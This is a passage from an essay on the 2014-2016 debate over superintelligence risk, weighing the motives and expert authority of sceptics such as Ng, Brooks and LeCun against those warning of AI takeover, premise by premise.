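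The first AI100 report, from 2016, stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found no argument for this claim in the report and thought it as strange as cancer researchers announcing that there would never be a cure. He suspected that the motive was "tribalism", an instinct to unite against what seemed to be an attack on AI.

He was right to ask for an argument. But the sentence began by mentioning films, so its writers may have meant to rule out only film robots, not every machine more intelligent than people. Haste or loose wording could explain the sentence as well as tribalism does. Bengio's account is better evidence that such motives exist, because he was describing his own mind, but it is evidence about only one person.

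### Yampolskiy, Baum and the trouble with motives

Yampolskiy explained scepticism more systematically. He suggested that some researchers do not know the literature, or know only weak versions of the argument, and that some have careers and stock options that depend on unhindered development. Others, he thought, dislike Hollywood's robots so much that they associate any mention of risk with them. He also suggested that some want to keep quiet because they fear regulation and another AI winter.

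These are all plausible, but his own catalogue of objections suggests that they don't explain everything. He sorted about 35 objections into categories and put only six under "biased". The others include claims that a machine cannot improve itself without limit, that AI can remain a tool, and that useful safety work is impossible today. Some are weak, but each makes a claim that a critic has to answer. The catalogue doesn't record how often people made each objection, so it cannot show which kind was most common.

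Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who suggested that some people might reject information about a machine that outperforms people because it might threaten their sense of self-worth. This would apply to the general public as much as to AI researchers, who might even gain self-worth from building such a machine. It therefore does little to explain why AI researchers in particular were sceptical.

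In GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Baum also considered the deliberate misuse of doubt. He distinguished scepticism that aims at better understanding from scepticism that serves other purposes. His paper examined a possibility and is not evidence that the sceptics of 2014 were acting politically. In *October Newsletter*, Baum introduced a second paper, on how to stop misinformation about superintelligence from spreading. That is a reasonable aim when a claim is known to be false, but much of the dispute was over unsettled claims.

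People who warn of takeover have motives too. Their institutes depend on donors who think the danger is real, and philosophers get more attention for predicting catastrophe than for predicting a quiet century. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and Ng later accused AI companies of spreading fear for profit. One reader of Alexander's post tried to explain why some researchers inside the field were worried. He thought people who are optimistic about powerful AI are more likely to become AI researchers, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to study planets.

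Alexander replied that one may distrust AI researchers as biased or non-researchers as ignorant, but that doing both rules out "ever trusting anyone". Yampolskiy comes close to doing both. He discounts outsiders as untrained, and AI researchers as either biased or experts in the wrong subject. That leaves specialists in AI safety, most of whom chose the work because they believed in the risk. He also compares sceptics to people who deny climate change and doubts that a sharp mind could study the best literature and remain unconvinced, though Davis had read Bostrom's book closely and was not persuaded. By Gieryn's definition, Yampolskiy was also doing boundary work, for the newer field of AI safety.

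A motive to give a particular answer makes testimony weaker evidence for that answer, but doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. A researcher with an interest in reassuring people might say the danger is small 90% of the time when it is small and 50% of the time when it is serious. Her reassurance would still favour the danger being small, but only by 1.8 to 1. A warning from her would favour the danger being serious by 5 to 1, because she had a reason not to give it. Likewise, Bostrom and Muehlhauser had an interest in making AI sound imminent, so it is to their credit that they gave later dates than the researchers in Bostrom's survey.

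### The dismissals as expert testimony

For a reader in 2015 who could not follow the technical arguments, the value of a dismissal depended on which premise it concerned.

Few of the sceptics denied premise 1, that people will probably build human-level AI. The researchers were the best available sources on what existing methods could not do. When Ng said that translation programs learned far less efficiently than people, or Brooks said that a Roomba could not recognize a person, readers had good reason to believe them. Their predictions of when human-level AI would arrive deserved much less trust, because nobody had shown any skill at making such predictions.

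Premise 2, the step to superintelligence, depends partly on the theory of computation, so Selman, Dietterich and Littman were speaking within their own field when they doubted a rapid intelligence explosion. Their doubts gave readers reason to think an explosion less likely, but not to rule it out, because McAllester and Schmidhuber, who knew the same theory, expected one.

AI researchers had no special authority on premise 3, that superior intelligence confers power over outcomes. Whether this is true depends on how armies, markets and governments would respond to a very capable machine. LeCun and Bostrom were both intelligent amateurs on that subject, so readers had to judge the arguments for themselves.

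The public testimony on premise 4, which concerns the goals of advanced machines, was weaker than it seemed. Researchers could say with authority that the systems of 2014 had no lasting goals. But most of those who went further denied that machines would be malicious or develop a will of their own, neither of which is part of the premise. Their authority as experts did not extend to the argument they had not addressed. In the 2016 survey, most of the machine-learning researchers asked about Russell's version of the argument called the problem real.

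The dismissals were most useful as evidence on premise 5. People who run laboratories know which problems are ready for work and what a graduate student could hope to finish, so Ng's statement that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI was useful evidence. But he may have undervalued work that would compete with his own, and Dietterich, Horvitz and Norvig, who had comparable experience, signed a letter calling for safety research to begin at once. The experts therefore disagreed more about how much of this work to do than about whether to do any. A reader who relied on their testimony alone would have supported a small research programme and left most of the field unchanged.
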